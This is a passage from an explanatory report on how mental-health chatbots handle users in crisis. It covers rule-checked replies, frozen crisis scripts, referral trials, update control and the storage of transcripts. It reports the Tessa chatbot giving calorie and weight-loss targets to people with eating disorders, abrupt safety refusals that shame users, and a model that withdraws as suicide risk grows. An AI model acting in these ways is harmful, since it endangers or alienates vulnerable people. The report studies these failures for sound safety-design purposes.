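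The policy also needs a rule for returning the conversation to the ordinary model. If that model takes over right after the crisis message, Tomas may get a tip about verbs just after disclosing suicidal thoughts. The psychologists who rated conversations for Areias and colleagues judged a premature return to ordinary dialogue inadequate. But a crisis script with no exit can trap a person in a loop, as Tessa's did.

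One workable rule would return control after the person has answered the safety question, seen a way to reach human help, and sent several messages with no further crisis cue. A change of subject alone should not be enough, since Tomas could go back to his cover letter without being any safer.

### Four rules and sixteen facts

The least fixed design lets a model write freely and checks each reply before the user sees it. For *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues built such a check around the decisions of two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both members of the research team. The team drafted the rules from published guidelines, and the trainees corrected and finalised them:

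- If the message signals a crisis, or the conversation is about self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource.
- If the person's distress or impairment is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed medical or mental health professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medication that it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numerical target or approve of the behaviour.

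To apply the rules, the software reduces each exchange to sixteen facts. Seven describe the message, including whether it mentions lethal means and how severe the distress is. Nine describe the reply, including whether it names a medication. A text search checks whether the reply contains 988 or 911, and a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, supplies the other fifteen facts.

Fixed logic then decides the outcome. The rule on crisis resources, for example, is

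violation = (severity is crisis OR context is self-harm) AND no recognised resource

The same sixteen facts always lead to the same verdict, and the software lists the rules and facts that produced it. If the only violation is a missing professional referral, the software keeps the reply and adds a line. If the reply breaks any other rule, the software replaces it with a fallback message.

The team used Z3, a program that can prove logical statements, to verify seven properties of the rules. One property reflects a clinician's decision that disordered eating should not trigger the crisis-resource rule unless the message also signals a crisis. The team also checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts, and each leads to exactly one outcome. Clinicians can have the proofs rerun in seconds after the rules change.

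Lyu and colleagues compared this system with a judge, the same Llama model reading the rules and deciding the outcome directly. The two methods reached the same outcome in 104 of 294 exchanges (35.4%), which does not show which method was right. But the judge was plainly wrong in one large group of cases. It required a crisis resource in 55 of the 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911. In a separate check, the same model identified a recognised resource in 54 of those 55 replies.

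The judge raised fewer false alarms than the rule system. Clinicians labelled 81 exchanges as not violating the crisis-resource rule. The rule system reported a violation in 39 of them (48.1%) and the judge in 23 (28.4%). Each missed two of the 13 real violations, but 13 is too few for a useful comparison. In a further sample of 50 exchanges chosen as benign, the rule system blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked 4. A false alarm is easier to fix when it can be traced to a named fact, but by then the system has already withheld a harmless reply from the person.

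The rule system's outcomes could vary because its deterministic rules used facts supplied by a non-deterministic model. At a temperature of 0.7 with three random seeds, the final outcome changed between runs in 37 of the 294 exchanges for the rule system and 30 for the judge. The rule system took about 14 seconds per exchange, compared with 4 for the judge.

### How consistent rules can act on wrong facts

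The proofs establish only what follows from the sixteen facts, not whether those facts are true. If Llama records no crisis signal and no distress in Tomas's remark about his family, the rules will let the chatbot's cheerful reply through, as designed. The system also reads one exchange at a time, so it can miss a danger that becomes clear only over several messages.

A rule can also be too narrow, even when the facts it is applied to are correct. The system recognises only 988 and 911, so it would treat a reply that gave a British user the Samaritans number as containing no recognised resource, and the proofs would still hold.

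When Llama cannot determine a fact, the system defaults to the more dangerous possibility. The researchers chose this default, and the clinicians kept it after seeing its downside. Much of that downside appeared after a revision in which the clinicians added non-suicidal self-injury as a trigger for crisis resources and narrowed the definition of acute distress. The team also reworded its questions to Llama.

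On the labelled messages, the revision raised the crisis signal's specificity from 27.6% to 60.5% but lowered its sensitivity from 94.4% to 83.3%. Only 18 messages were relevant, so the signal missed three instead of one. The team then ran the old and new versions on the same 500 "boundary" prompts, health questions that resemble dangerous ones but that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless. The number of blocked replies rose from 30 (6.0%) to 80 (16.0%).

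The main cause of this was the new wording of the questions. In 56 exchanges it led Llama to leave acute distress undetermined, and the system treated every one as a crisis and blocked the reply. The new rules contributed very little. When the team applied them to the facts extracted earlier, only one outcome in 500 changed. Rerunning the proofs could not have revealed the problem with the wording, because the rules worked as intended on the facts they received.

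Other defaults also have drawbacks. If the system had ignored undetermined facts, it would have blocked 24 of the 500 replies, but it might also have missed a crisis that Llama had left undetermined. Sending every exchange with an undetermined fact to a person would have meant 431 reviews. Under the cautious default, only 56 replies reached the user unchanged, and most of the rest gained a referral line. Lyu and colleagues concluded that the system was not ready for deployment.

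The evaluation also did not cover the fallback messages or the added referral line, which were placeholders awaiting clinicians' approval. The 16.0% therefore measures how often the system would replace a reply, but not whether the replacement would be better.

### Verifying the risk before changing the reply

Areias and colleagues freeze the procedure but let the model generate the wording. After the classifier and the second check described earlier confirm a risk, the software adds the crisis protocol to the chatbot's instructions.

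To test how the safety system affects replies, the team simulated patients using 200 profiles based on the posts in CRADLE Bench. The simulated patients talked to OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and the open-source model Qwen3.5-27B, with and without the system. Each pair of conversations was identical up to the first confirmed risk, so later differences are easier to attribute to the system. Five licensed psychologists rated the responses without knowing whether the system was on.

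| Chatbot | Safety system | Proper response | Too weak | No meaningful response | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | Off | 62.9% | 31.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5-chat | On | 88.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 28.3% | 63.9% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 87.5% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 8.1% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between conversations. Even without the protocol, neither chatbot often ignored the danger. Most of the improvement came from replacing weak responses, such as a general list of resources where the person needed a direct recommendation. The chatbots' results were far apart without the protocol and about the same with it, so the protocol seems to have made up for much of the difference between them.

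The psychologists saw no clear loss of rapport with GPT-5-chat and a small gain with Qwen, though nobody has validated the scale they used. The size of the benefit is uncertain, with a plausible range of 7 to 50 percentage points for GPT-5-chat. All the patients were simulated, and nine of the ten researchers worked for Sword Health, which developed the system. The researchers also switched the whole system on or off for the comparison, so it does not show how much the second check improved the replies.

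With the system on, about one response in eight still fell short of the psychologists' standard. An operator using this design can promise that it will follow an approved procedure, but not that a person will read a particular sentence.

### How Tessa stopped being a closed script

Fully scripted systems can change too, as Tessa did in 2022. University researchers had written its conversations with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. It ran on X2AI's platform (the company was later called Cass). According to Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the researchers tested Tessa as a closed system before NEDA put it on its website in February 2022.

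The researchers never controlled all of Tessa's software. Chan and colleagues called Tessa a hybrid because the company's platform supplied the crisis script and an algorithm that classified the tone of users' comments. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (2023) argues that for this reason Tessa was not truly rule-based. Still, the researchers had written or approved the core conversations, and Tessa could not compose new answers.

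That changed later in 2022. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said a "systems upgrade" had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its advice included a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. NEDA announced on 30 May that it had taken Tessa down, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots.

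NEDA and Cass disagree about whether anyone approved the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about the changes and that NEDA would not have approved them. Rauws said the changes were part of NEDA's contract. People connected with Tessa still described it as a closed system after the upgrade. Thompson called it a "closed product" in an email to VentureBeat, and on 31 May Fortune (2023) reported that, according to Tessa's creator, it had a limited number of programmed responses.

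In October 2022, NEDA had already passed on screenshots in which Tessa steered a user from "unhealthy" snacks to "healthy" ones, advice that can reinforce disordered eating. Rauws said this text came from the script, not from generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original design, denied her team had written it. If both are right, someone else added it to the script. Rauws also said NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer in early 2023, but Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

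Tessa taught prevention and was not a crisis service, but an operator that buys a crisis script from an outside company could lose control of it in the same way.

### Keeping control of changes

A frozen policy needs one named owner, preferably a clinician, who can refuse a change. If another company runs the software, the contract should require the owner's written approval for any update that affects replies. Such a clause would have made clear to NEDA and Cass who had to approve the 2022 upgrade.

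The policy also needs a version number that covers all six parts listed at the start of this section. The version should change whenever the threshold or the model changes, even if the crisis message stays the same. The version history should record who proposed each edit, who approved it and why. For Tessa, this history would have shown who added the line about snacks. Anthropic promises in its protocol to review its detection and responses regularly, but the protocol includes no owner, version or timetable.

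Before a new version goes live, staff should run regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of cases to check that the change has not broken anything that used to work. One possible division of labour is as follows.

| Proposed change | Who approves it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline entry | Directory editor and a second person | The number, its hours and the countries where it appears |
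| Crisis wording | Policy owner | Every kind of message that can lead to it |
| Rules, or questions put to a fact-finding model | Policy owner and an engineer | The whole system, on both crisis and ordinary messages |
| Model version or system prompt | Policy owner and an engineer | Repeated runs, including long conversations |
| Detector threshold | Policy owner | Misses and false alarms on recent labelled cases |

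A script is easy to test because every sentence in the output should appear on the approved list. Staff could send Tessa a few hundred unexpected questions after each update and search the answers for any sentence that isn't on the list. Generated replies can vary, so each test message needs repeated runs. If a model gives a bad reply to a test message 5% of the time, three runs will all look fine about 86% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad reply at least once.

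Testing cannot catch every problem, so someone also has to read real conversations. Seven reviewers each spent up to two hours a month reading Tessa's transcripts, and together they spent no more than 60 hours over six months. They presented problems to the group and tracked each change. Some fixes created new faults. For example, after the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID, people could no longer stop Tessa from messaging them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing transcripts regularly even after a program is final.

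Each approval should expire, perhaps after six months, because slang, helplines and clinical advice change even when the software does not. The approved policy should keep running after that date, since switching it off would give people in crisis whatever the ordinary model wrote. The owner should receive an alert, and the company should block other changes to the chatbot until the review is complete. If a regulator treats the chatbot as a medical device, some changes may need further steps.

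Some problems can't wait for a full review, such as a dead helpline number or a bad update like OpenAI's in April 2025. On-call staff could be allowed to restore the last approved version, remove a faulty entry or replace generated replies with the static message, but they should not write new crisis text. The policy owner would review the edit the next day, and the software would undo it after a few days unless the owner had approved it. Removals should instead stay in force until someone has confirmed a replacement, because undoing one would restore the faulty entry.

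## Do fixed replies help people, and what is lost when the system stops learning?

Clinicians can approve a crisis reply before release, but their approval does not show that the reply helps the people who read it. Researchers have tested fixed crisis messages online in at least three randomised trials. In two of them, people who got more than a list of services or a phone number were more likely to report using a crisis service. The third found no difference, and none measured self-harm or suicide attempts.

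Fixed replies also make some people feel dismissed, and a system that never changes misses later improvements. However, some of the evidence for these drawbacks is about how models behave without a script.

### Three trials of automated referrals

The largest trial ran on Koko, an app where anonymous users describe a stressful situation and other users write back. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested messages meant to overcome people's reluctance to contact a crisis service. Classifiers screened posts for possible crises, and human moderators checked uncertain cases. Of the 39,450 people who joined Koko during six weeks in 2017, 1,580 wrote a post identified as a possible crisis.

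All 1,580 participants saw a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on using Koko as usual. The other group rated how likely they were to try the services, and only about one in five said "very likely". The rest of that group got a menu of common reasons for hesitating, and tapping a reason opened a few sentences of prewritten text. Just over half said they only wanted to chat, and 42.5% did not want the police called. Those worried about police involvement could read that it happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

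Typically about 11 hours after showing the list, Koko asked whether people had tried any of the services. Among the 652 who answered, 48.9% of those offered the extra help said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is one more person using a service for every 11 offered the extra help. Counting everyone who did not answer as not having used a service lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person for every 23.

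There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. People were reporting to the same bot that had urged them to seek help, and one of the three researchers had co-founded Koko. Even among people who had told Koko at the start that they were not in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Either many of them had played down their distress, or some said they had "tried" a service after doing little more than opening a link.

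*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the same idea on the website of 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline. The trial randomised 1,222 people whose answers to an online self-test showed severe suicidal thoughts and who were reluctant to contact the helpline, and 772 of them finished. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) is a study of people whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis and referred to Koko.

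| Trial | Control group received | Tested group received | Used a service, control | Used a service, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | A list of services | The list, a question about using it, and answers to common worries | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues | A question about their reluctance, then general advice | The same question, then advice written for the reason they gave | 35.7% | 33.1% |
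| Cohen and colleagues | The 988 hotline | A one-minute enhanced response | 38.6% | 78.0% |

The Dutch figures are based on whether people clicked through to the helpline at the end, while the others are based on what people said they had done. The Dutch result is also informative because its margin of error allows for a benefit of at most about four percentage points, less than half the difference on Koko.

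One possible explanation is that both Dutch groups had to say why they might not want to talk to a counsellor, so only the advice that followed differed. On Koko, the control group was never asked about using the services. Being asked may have caused much of the effect there, as Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledged. They also found that reading about more barriers, or about any particular one, did not make people more likely to use a service.

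The way the Dutch trial ended may also have led more people to choose the helpline. Fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. At the end of the trial, everyone was given two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and about a third of each group chose the helpline. The comparison is loose because the participants had volunteered for a study, but it suggests that operators should test where a helpline link appears as carefully as the words around it.

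Cohen and colleagues found a much larger difference, but people reported whether they had used "the resources provided to them", and the two groups had received different responses, so the result doesn't show that twice as many people called 988. The tested group did report a greater fall in hopelessness ten minutes later. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, with a plausible range from almost zero to two-thirds.

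Koko also asked people to rate its bot, and nearly three-quarters called their experience good. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a company using ratings alone would have had no reason to prefer the version that led more people to report using a crisis service.

### From using a helpline to being safer

A referral can protect someone only if they act on it and the service then helps. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who contact them. The referral message adds to that benefit only when it leads someone to make contact who otherwise wouldn't have, so its effect on safety is very hard to measure.

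Suppose that 5% of people who do not contact a service attempt suicide within a month, and that contact lowers this to 4% (both figures are invented). If a message raises contact from 39.8% to 48.9%, as on Koko, attempts fall from 4.60% to 4.51%. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

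where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. About 460 people per group would be enough to detect the change in helpline use. Detecting the change in attempts would take about 820,000 per group, all of whom would have to answer the follow-up. That explains why researchers measure referrals, and why a successful referral trial is weak evidence about safety.

Some fixed texts are designed to reduce self-harm. One is the volitional help sheet, on which people plan specific ways to avoid harming themselves. *Randomised controlled trial of a brief theory-based online intervention to reduce self-harm* notes that the paper version has reduced self-harm in clinical samples. Other researchers have tried delivering a crisis plan by chat. *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* randomised 51 adolescents among three interventions, about 17 in each. A trial of this size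 can show whether such a session is practical, but it provides only preliminary evidence of whether it works.

These trials are easier to run when the reply stays fixed. Koko ran no other A/B tests during its trial, so the two groups differed only in the messages under study. If a reply raised helpline use by 9 points, but the company installed a new model halfway through the trial and the benefit disappeared, the measured increase would be about 4.5 points. That figure matches neither version's effect, and detecting it would take about four times as many participants.

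However, the results may not carry over to a general chatbot. According to *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (2018), Koko users at around the time of the trial could write posts of up to 950 characters and receive responses of up to 600, and the platform did not support repeated exchanges between the same two people. The Dutch participants were filling in a questionnaire. None of the three trials tested what happens when a prewritten message interrupts a conversation like the one with Tomas, who had been chatting for a dozen messages before he hinted at his despair.

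### How people react to scripted warnings

Interviews suggest that the interruption can hurt. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. They asked about refusals, defined broadly to include blunt system messages and replies in which the model changes the subject.

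Several users took refusals personally. One said she felt ashamed when a message suggested she had raised something inappropriate. Another felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor after he mentioned how alcohol affects people as they age. A third became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek assistance, but he later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so the advice was easy to follow. He would probably have given the reply a thumbs-down if he had rated it that night.

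The survey ratings were milder than the interview responses. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to the midpoint. Both groups expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused themselves, and the examples came largely from complaints in the news and on Reddit. The study is therefore good evidence of how refusals can go wrong, but not of how often they do.

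The woman who felt shame at blunt messages came to prefer them to the softer style, because she could tell when a safety rule had taken over. She found boilerplate mixed into the chatbot's usual voice more insidious, since it made her less sure what she was reading. This supports showing approved crisis text as a separate notice, with wording that blames the system's limits and not the user. She thought well of a message in which the companion app Replika apologised and said it was still learning to talk about the topic.

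Ni and Yang call this kind of injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm", meaning distress caused when a safety protocol suddenly ends an emotional conversation. They argue it could leave people ashamed or less willing to seek help in future. They are concerned with scripted text and forced endings, and their direct evidence is limited to one translated social media post by a distressed user and interviews from earlier research.

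Their proposed remedy is itself a fixed procedure. The chatbot would explain its limits early, acknowledge the person's feelings before mentioning a rule, offer two to four safe choices, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline, and then check that the plan suits the person. An operator could freeze those steps while leaving the wording to the model. Nobody appears to have tested whether the procedure reduces the harm it is meant to prevent.

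### Withdrawal without a script

A model can also withdraw from someone in distress without a script or filter. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* (2026) summarises a study with UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees role-played five fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, including hopelessness, earlier suicidal thoughts and a previous suicide attempt. The therapists worded each disclosure themselves and checked the model's reply for five things that clinical guidelines recommend.

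Across 829 replies, the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to reach out to someone. It named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, in 41% of replies and invited the person to keep talking in only 14%. It was about one-sixth as likely to make that invitation at the seventh disclosure as at the first. The estimated chance that the model directly addressed a client's first disclosure was about 85% for past self-harm without suicidal intent, but about 27% for past suicidal thoughts.

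The study is sometimes relevant to arguments against scripts because it shows what withdrawal looks like, but it examines trained behaviour rather than scripts. If anything, it supports fixing part of the reply. An approved closing line such as "We can keep talking while you decide whom to contact" would appear after the seventh disclosure as reliably as after the first. The results come from one fairly small model, five of the 5,040 possible orders of disclosure, and therapists acting as clients, so they cannot show how often real users meet this problem or how it affects them.

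Rewarding a model too heavily for inviting people to stay also carries risks. The guidelines behind the study describe how a trained person should behave, and a conversation with a chatbot may delay contact with one. The mental health experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed considered human connection essential in a crisis. An operator that trained its model to keep distressed people talking would also come close to rewarding session length, the incentive described earlier. A fixed line can invite someone to stay without training the model to prolong the conversation.

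### What to offer someone who won't call

Many fixed replies rely on sending people to a helpline, but people often turn elsewhere. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and 33% said they chose the chatbot because they feared other people's judgement. The respondents are not typical of everyone in crisis, since they all used chatbots and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described.

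*Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024* found that, of those who sought help for a crisis, 17.5% contacted 988, while 53.2% went to a health care provider and 39.8% to family and friends. A reply could therefore give the crisis number and also offer to help the person write to a friend or contact their doctor. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes another option, in which Koko offers social media users short self-guided exercises on subjects such as self-harm.

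The policy also needs a reply for someone who refuses outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) measured how many refusals, up to ten, a chatbot could receive before it stopped recommending such help. The paper also drew four principles for these conversations from clinical guidelines and related sources: name specific sources of help, admit the limits of a chatbot, ask what is stopping the person, and persist more when the danger is greater. A single static message can meet the first two, but the others require at least a few branches, such as Koko's menu of reasons.

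Such branches do not need a generative model. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) developed a version of the Koko approach that runs entirely on if-then rules.

Human crisis services combine fixed and flexible parts too. The German service krisenchat, described in *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*, supports young people by WhatsApp and text message. Its counsellors have written guidelines and screening questions, and must call a specialist, available at any hour, if someone is acutely suicidal. Between these fixed steps, they listen, comfort the person and work on the problem with them. One professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues similarly described risk assessment as a set series of questions in which each "yes" raises the level of concern.

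These accounts describe how services work but do not compare their results with those of a stricter script. They fit best with a policy that fixes the questions, the referral and the point at which a human takes over, but leaves the rest of the conversation flexible. The comparison with chatbots is also limited, because a chatbot may miss a bad reaction to a standard question that a counsellor could notice.

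### The cost of never updating the model

An operator that pins its model gives up later improvements, which can be large. In May 2026, OpenAI updated its policies and training so that ChatGPT would take more account of earlier warning signs. In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. When the warning signs appeared in separate conversations, the improvement in harm-to-others cases was 52%.

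As with its other results, OpenAI gave no underlying rates, but the 50% figure limits what the earlier rate could have been. If it means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier share was at most two-thirds, because the new share cannot exceed 100%. At least a third of these difficult test conversations would then have received an inadequate response before the update. An operator that had frozen the older model would still have that failure rate.

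The improvement seems to have done little harm elsewhere. In ordinary conversations, OpenAI's testers showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the safety summaries, though this test was also internal.

OpenAI credited the advice of mental health experts for the May training but has not said what data it used. In October 2025, it said that real conversations helped it find where risks emerged before it retrained its models. The May results therefore show what an operator may lose by never updating a model, but not the effect of keeping crisis conversations out of training. An operator with a strict do-not-learn flag can still retrain on examples from other sources.

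To measure directly how much the flag limits a model's improvement, an operator could train two copies of the same model, one on real high-distress conversations, used with permission, and the other on the same number of substitutes. Both would then reply to a separate set of real conversations, and clinicians would compare the replies without knowing which model wrote each one. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

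### Can invented conversations replace real ones?

The obvious substitutes for real transcripts are conversations written by clinicians and synthetic ones generated by a model. Clinician-written examples are affordable for a large company. If a clinician can write six an hour and charges $100 an hour (invented figures), 5,000 examples cost about $83,000. They also show the model a good reply, whereas a real transcript may contain a bad one. The training on simulated patients described earlier raised clinicians' ratings of a chatbot's skill, so some progress is possible without real transcripts.

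The user's side is harder to invent. Most evidence on how well synthetic crises match real ones is indirect, and much of it comes from detectors. The Mila and Verily detectors discussed earlier both did worse outside their own synthetic test sets, which suggests that the invented messages were too easy.

Clinicians may also write differently from people in crisis. The therapists in the Sentio study expressed each risk factor in clinical language, and the university acknowledges that they are not the people most likely to turn to a chatbot in a crisis. A therapist playing Tomas might state his hopelessness plainly, whereas the real cue was a remark about a forty-first job application.

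A random sample of real conversations can catch patterns that nobody writing invented ones would think of. If one crisis conversation in 1,000 contains a particular way of hinting at danger, a random sample of 5,000 real crisis conversations has a 99.3% chance of including it, because 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993. Five thousand invented conversations will include it only if one of the writers has heard of it. This advantage shrinks if the operator uses a detector to find the real conversations, because the detector is most likely to miss the strangest cues.

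The Koko trial took a middle course. Before writing their messages, the team asked thousands of users why they had avoided the crisis services. Trained raters sorted a random 245 of the answers, and the results showed which worries were common enough to address. About 13% thought they were not really in danger and could cope by themselves. The team decided not to address this belief, because the software could not tell whether these users were right and contradicting them might have put them off.

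The Dutch researchers ran a pilot study among their own users and arrived at a different list of reasons. The reason people chose most often in their trial, at about 27%, was that their problems were not serious enough for the helpline. An operator that had copied Koko's messages would have had no reply to that reason.

In both cases, people learned from users in distress and then wrote fixed text, without training any model on what the users had said. The strictest do-not-learn flag would still forbid this, because the users' answers changed the system. An operator could make an exception for answers to a separate, voluntary question, asked after the crisis, about why the person did or did not use the help offered. The operator could then improve the script without using the crisis transcript.

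Real conversations are also useful for checking substitutes such as synthetic ones. Suppose a chatbot responds well in 95% of synthetic crises but only 80% of real ones (invented figures). Testing only on synthetic crises would put the failure rate at one in 20, when it is really one in five. A few hundred real conversations, donated with consent and kept out of training, could reveal a gap of that size. The flag's definition would have to permit this use, as it would for any data that guides a launch.

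### How approved replies go out of date

Even a reply that works well in a trial will go out of date. In 2017, Koko referred Americans to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which has since changed its name and taken the number 988. Koko also reassured users that emergency services get involved in fewer than 1% of cases, a figure that could stop being true. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues said she distrusted 988 because it had checked her location. If a crisis line changes how it handles callers' locations, an old sentence about police visits could mislead the people most worried about them.

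New slang affects who sees the reply. In the earlier example, a detector with 90% sensitivity misses 150 of 1,500 people in crisis each week. If changes in language lower its sensitivity by one percentage point a month (an invented rate), after a year it will miss 330 people a week, though the approved message has not changed. A review that restored the original sensitivity every six months would keep weekly misses at or below 240.

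The way people use chatbots can change even more than their vocabulary. The software in the Koko trial assessed one short post at a time. By 2026, OpenAI was training ChatGPT to connect a sign of distress in one conversation with an ordinary-looking request in another. Clinicians who approved a policy for single messages would not have considered that case, and the policy would have no visible fault. Staff can check whether a phone number still works by calling it, but someone has to see what people write to learn that they have begun to describe or reveal their distress differently.

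## What may be stored from a crisis conversation, and who may see it?

Staff can study how people describe their distress only if the operator stores their messages. But a stored conversation can reach people the user didn't expect to read it. Outside contractors have read ChatGPT conversations, publishers' lawyers have obtained millions of them for a copyright case, and a crisis line has licensed its texts to a company that makes customer service software.

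### Four separate permissions

An operator's software must process Tomas's message about suicide live to run the detector and write a reply. The operator can also store the message, let staff read it, or use it for training. A rule about one of these four uses does not settle whether the others are allowed.

A chatbot can process a live conversation without keeping a lasting copy, by holding it in working memory and discarding it when the session ends. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes such a service for business customers, Zero Data Retention, under which the company never logs the messages or the replies. An operator can also store conversations but allow very few people to read them. When a court made OpenAI preserve chats that users had deleted in 2025, the company allowed only a small legal and security team to access them.

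If an operator promises only to delete a crisis conversation after 30 days, staff may still read it on day two or copy it into a training set.

### Six ways to store a crisis conversation

| Option | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No storage | Later leaks, staff access and court orders | The live session, and any copy a supplier keeps |
| Short retention | Leaks and demands that come after deletion | The text until then, and copies made in the meantime |
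| Removal of identifying details | A reader searching for a name or phone number | The story, which someone may recognise |
| Separate store with restricted access | Browsing by staff and use by other teams | Misuse by those with access, and court orders |
| Only the detector's score and the version of the reply | Anyone reading the user's words | The fact that the operator suspected a crisis |
| Storage with consent | Uses the person has not agreed to | Other people mentioned in the conversation |

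An operator can combine these options, for example by keeping full transcripts in a restricted store for a few days and then deleting everything except the scores.

Storing nothing gives the strongest protection, but then Tomas could not reopen his cover letter the next day. The operator also may not control every copy. A small mental health service that runs on another company's model has to send each message to that company. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for text sent through its programming interface. Customers can negotiate zero retention, but Anthropic may keep data longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law.

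Some models may not be available without the provider storing conversations. According to a copy of a company notice on a Hacker News mirror, since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has kept all text sent to or written by its Mythos-class models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. A crisis service using one of these models could not honestly promise that nobody stores the conversation, even if its own servers kept nothing.

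With short retention, the amount of text at risk grows in proportion to the time the operator keeps it:

stored sessions = sessions flagged per week × weeks kept

The detector in the earlier invented example flagged 11,335 users a week. If each had one flagged session, a leak would expose about 3,200 sessions under a two-day retention limit, 49,000 under a 30-day limit and almost 1.2 million under a two-year limit. Two days would still leave time for a slower model to check the whole conversation.

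A restricted store needs a short list of people who may open it and a record of each time they do. Requiring a written reason for each access makes that record easier to audit. A court could still order the operator to hand over the contents.

Consent covers only the person who gives it. Tomas's transcript also describes his family, and the operator would probably never ask them.

### Why removing names may not hide the person

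Software can remove names and contact details from a transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI uses a small model called Privacy Filter for this. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) lists eight kinds of text it looks for: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, account numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, and passwords or similar secrets. The filter often keeps other personal context by design. OpenAI warns against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity and advises extra caution with medical text.

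A crisis conversation is full of that other context. Suppose Tomas lives in a town of 200,000 people, where 2% are looking for work, one in 200 of those has his occupation, and one in ten of those is about his age. If these invented shares are independent, the number of people who fit is

200,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 2

The people most likely to recognise an anonymous crisis text are often those the writer wanted to hide it from. Even if the filter removes the name of the town, a reader who knew him could still work out who he is. His sister would need even fewer details, since she may already know about the forty applications.

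The filter will also miss some details it should catch. If it finds 98% of them (also an invented figure) and a long conversation contains 20, there is a 33% chance that at least one gets through, because 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33. Removing more text would lower the risk, but it could also remove what a clinician needs to understand the conversation. For example, removing the remark about Tomas's family would also remove his first crisis cue.

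### A minimal record of Tomas's session

An operator that keeps no text can still record what its software did. This invented record covers Tomas's first evening.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48213, chosen at random |
| Week | 5–11 October 2026 |
| Detector version | 7.2 |
| Highest score | 90–100% |
| Earlier messages scoring above 10% | 1 |
| Reply sent | Crisis message 12, from policy version 3.1 |
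| Helpline entry shown | 31 |
| Permitted use | Checking the crisis policy; no training |
| Delete on | 9 January 2027 |

The record leaves out the user's words and account. It gives the week rather than the exact time, because someone could match an exact time to a login, and a score range rather than the exact score, because someone could match an exact score to another table. The helpline entry could also identify someone if only one person in a small country saw that helpline all week, in which case the operator should leave the field blank.

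With this record, staff could find everyone who received a faulty helpline number, but could not contact them. They could also see that the detector had registered something before the explicit disclosure. They could not see whether the reply suited what Tomas had written or whether he objected to it, so the record is weak evidence about harm.

This record has no session number, so it cannot replace the do-not-learn flag. The operator has to keep the flag until it has deleted every copy of the transcript that the flag covers. If the flag expires after 90 days but a copy stays in a training store for five years, that copy will look like ordinary data from day 91.

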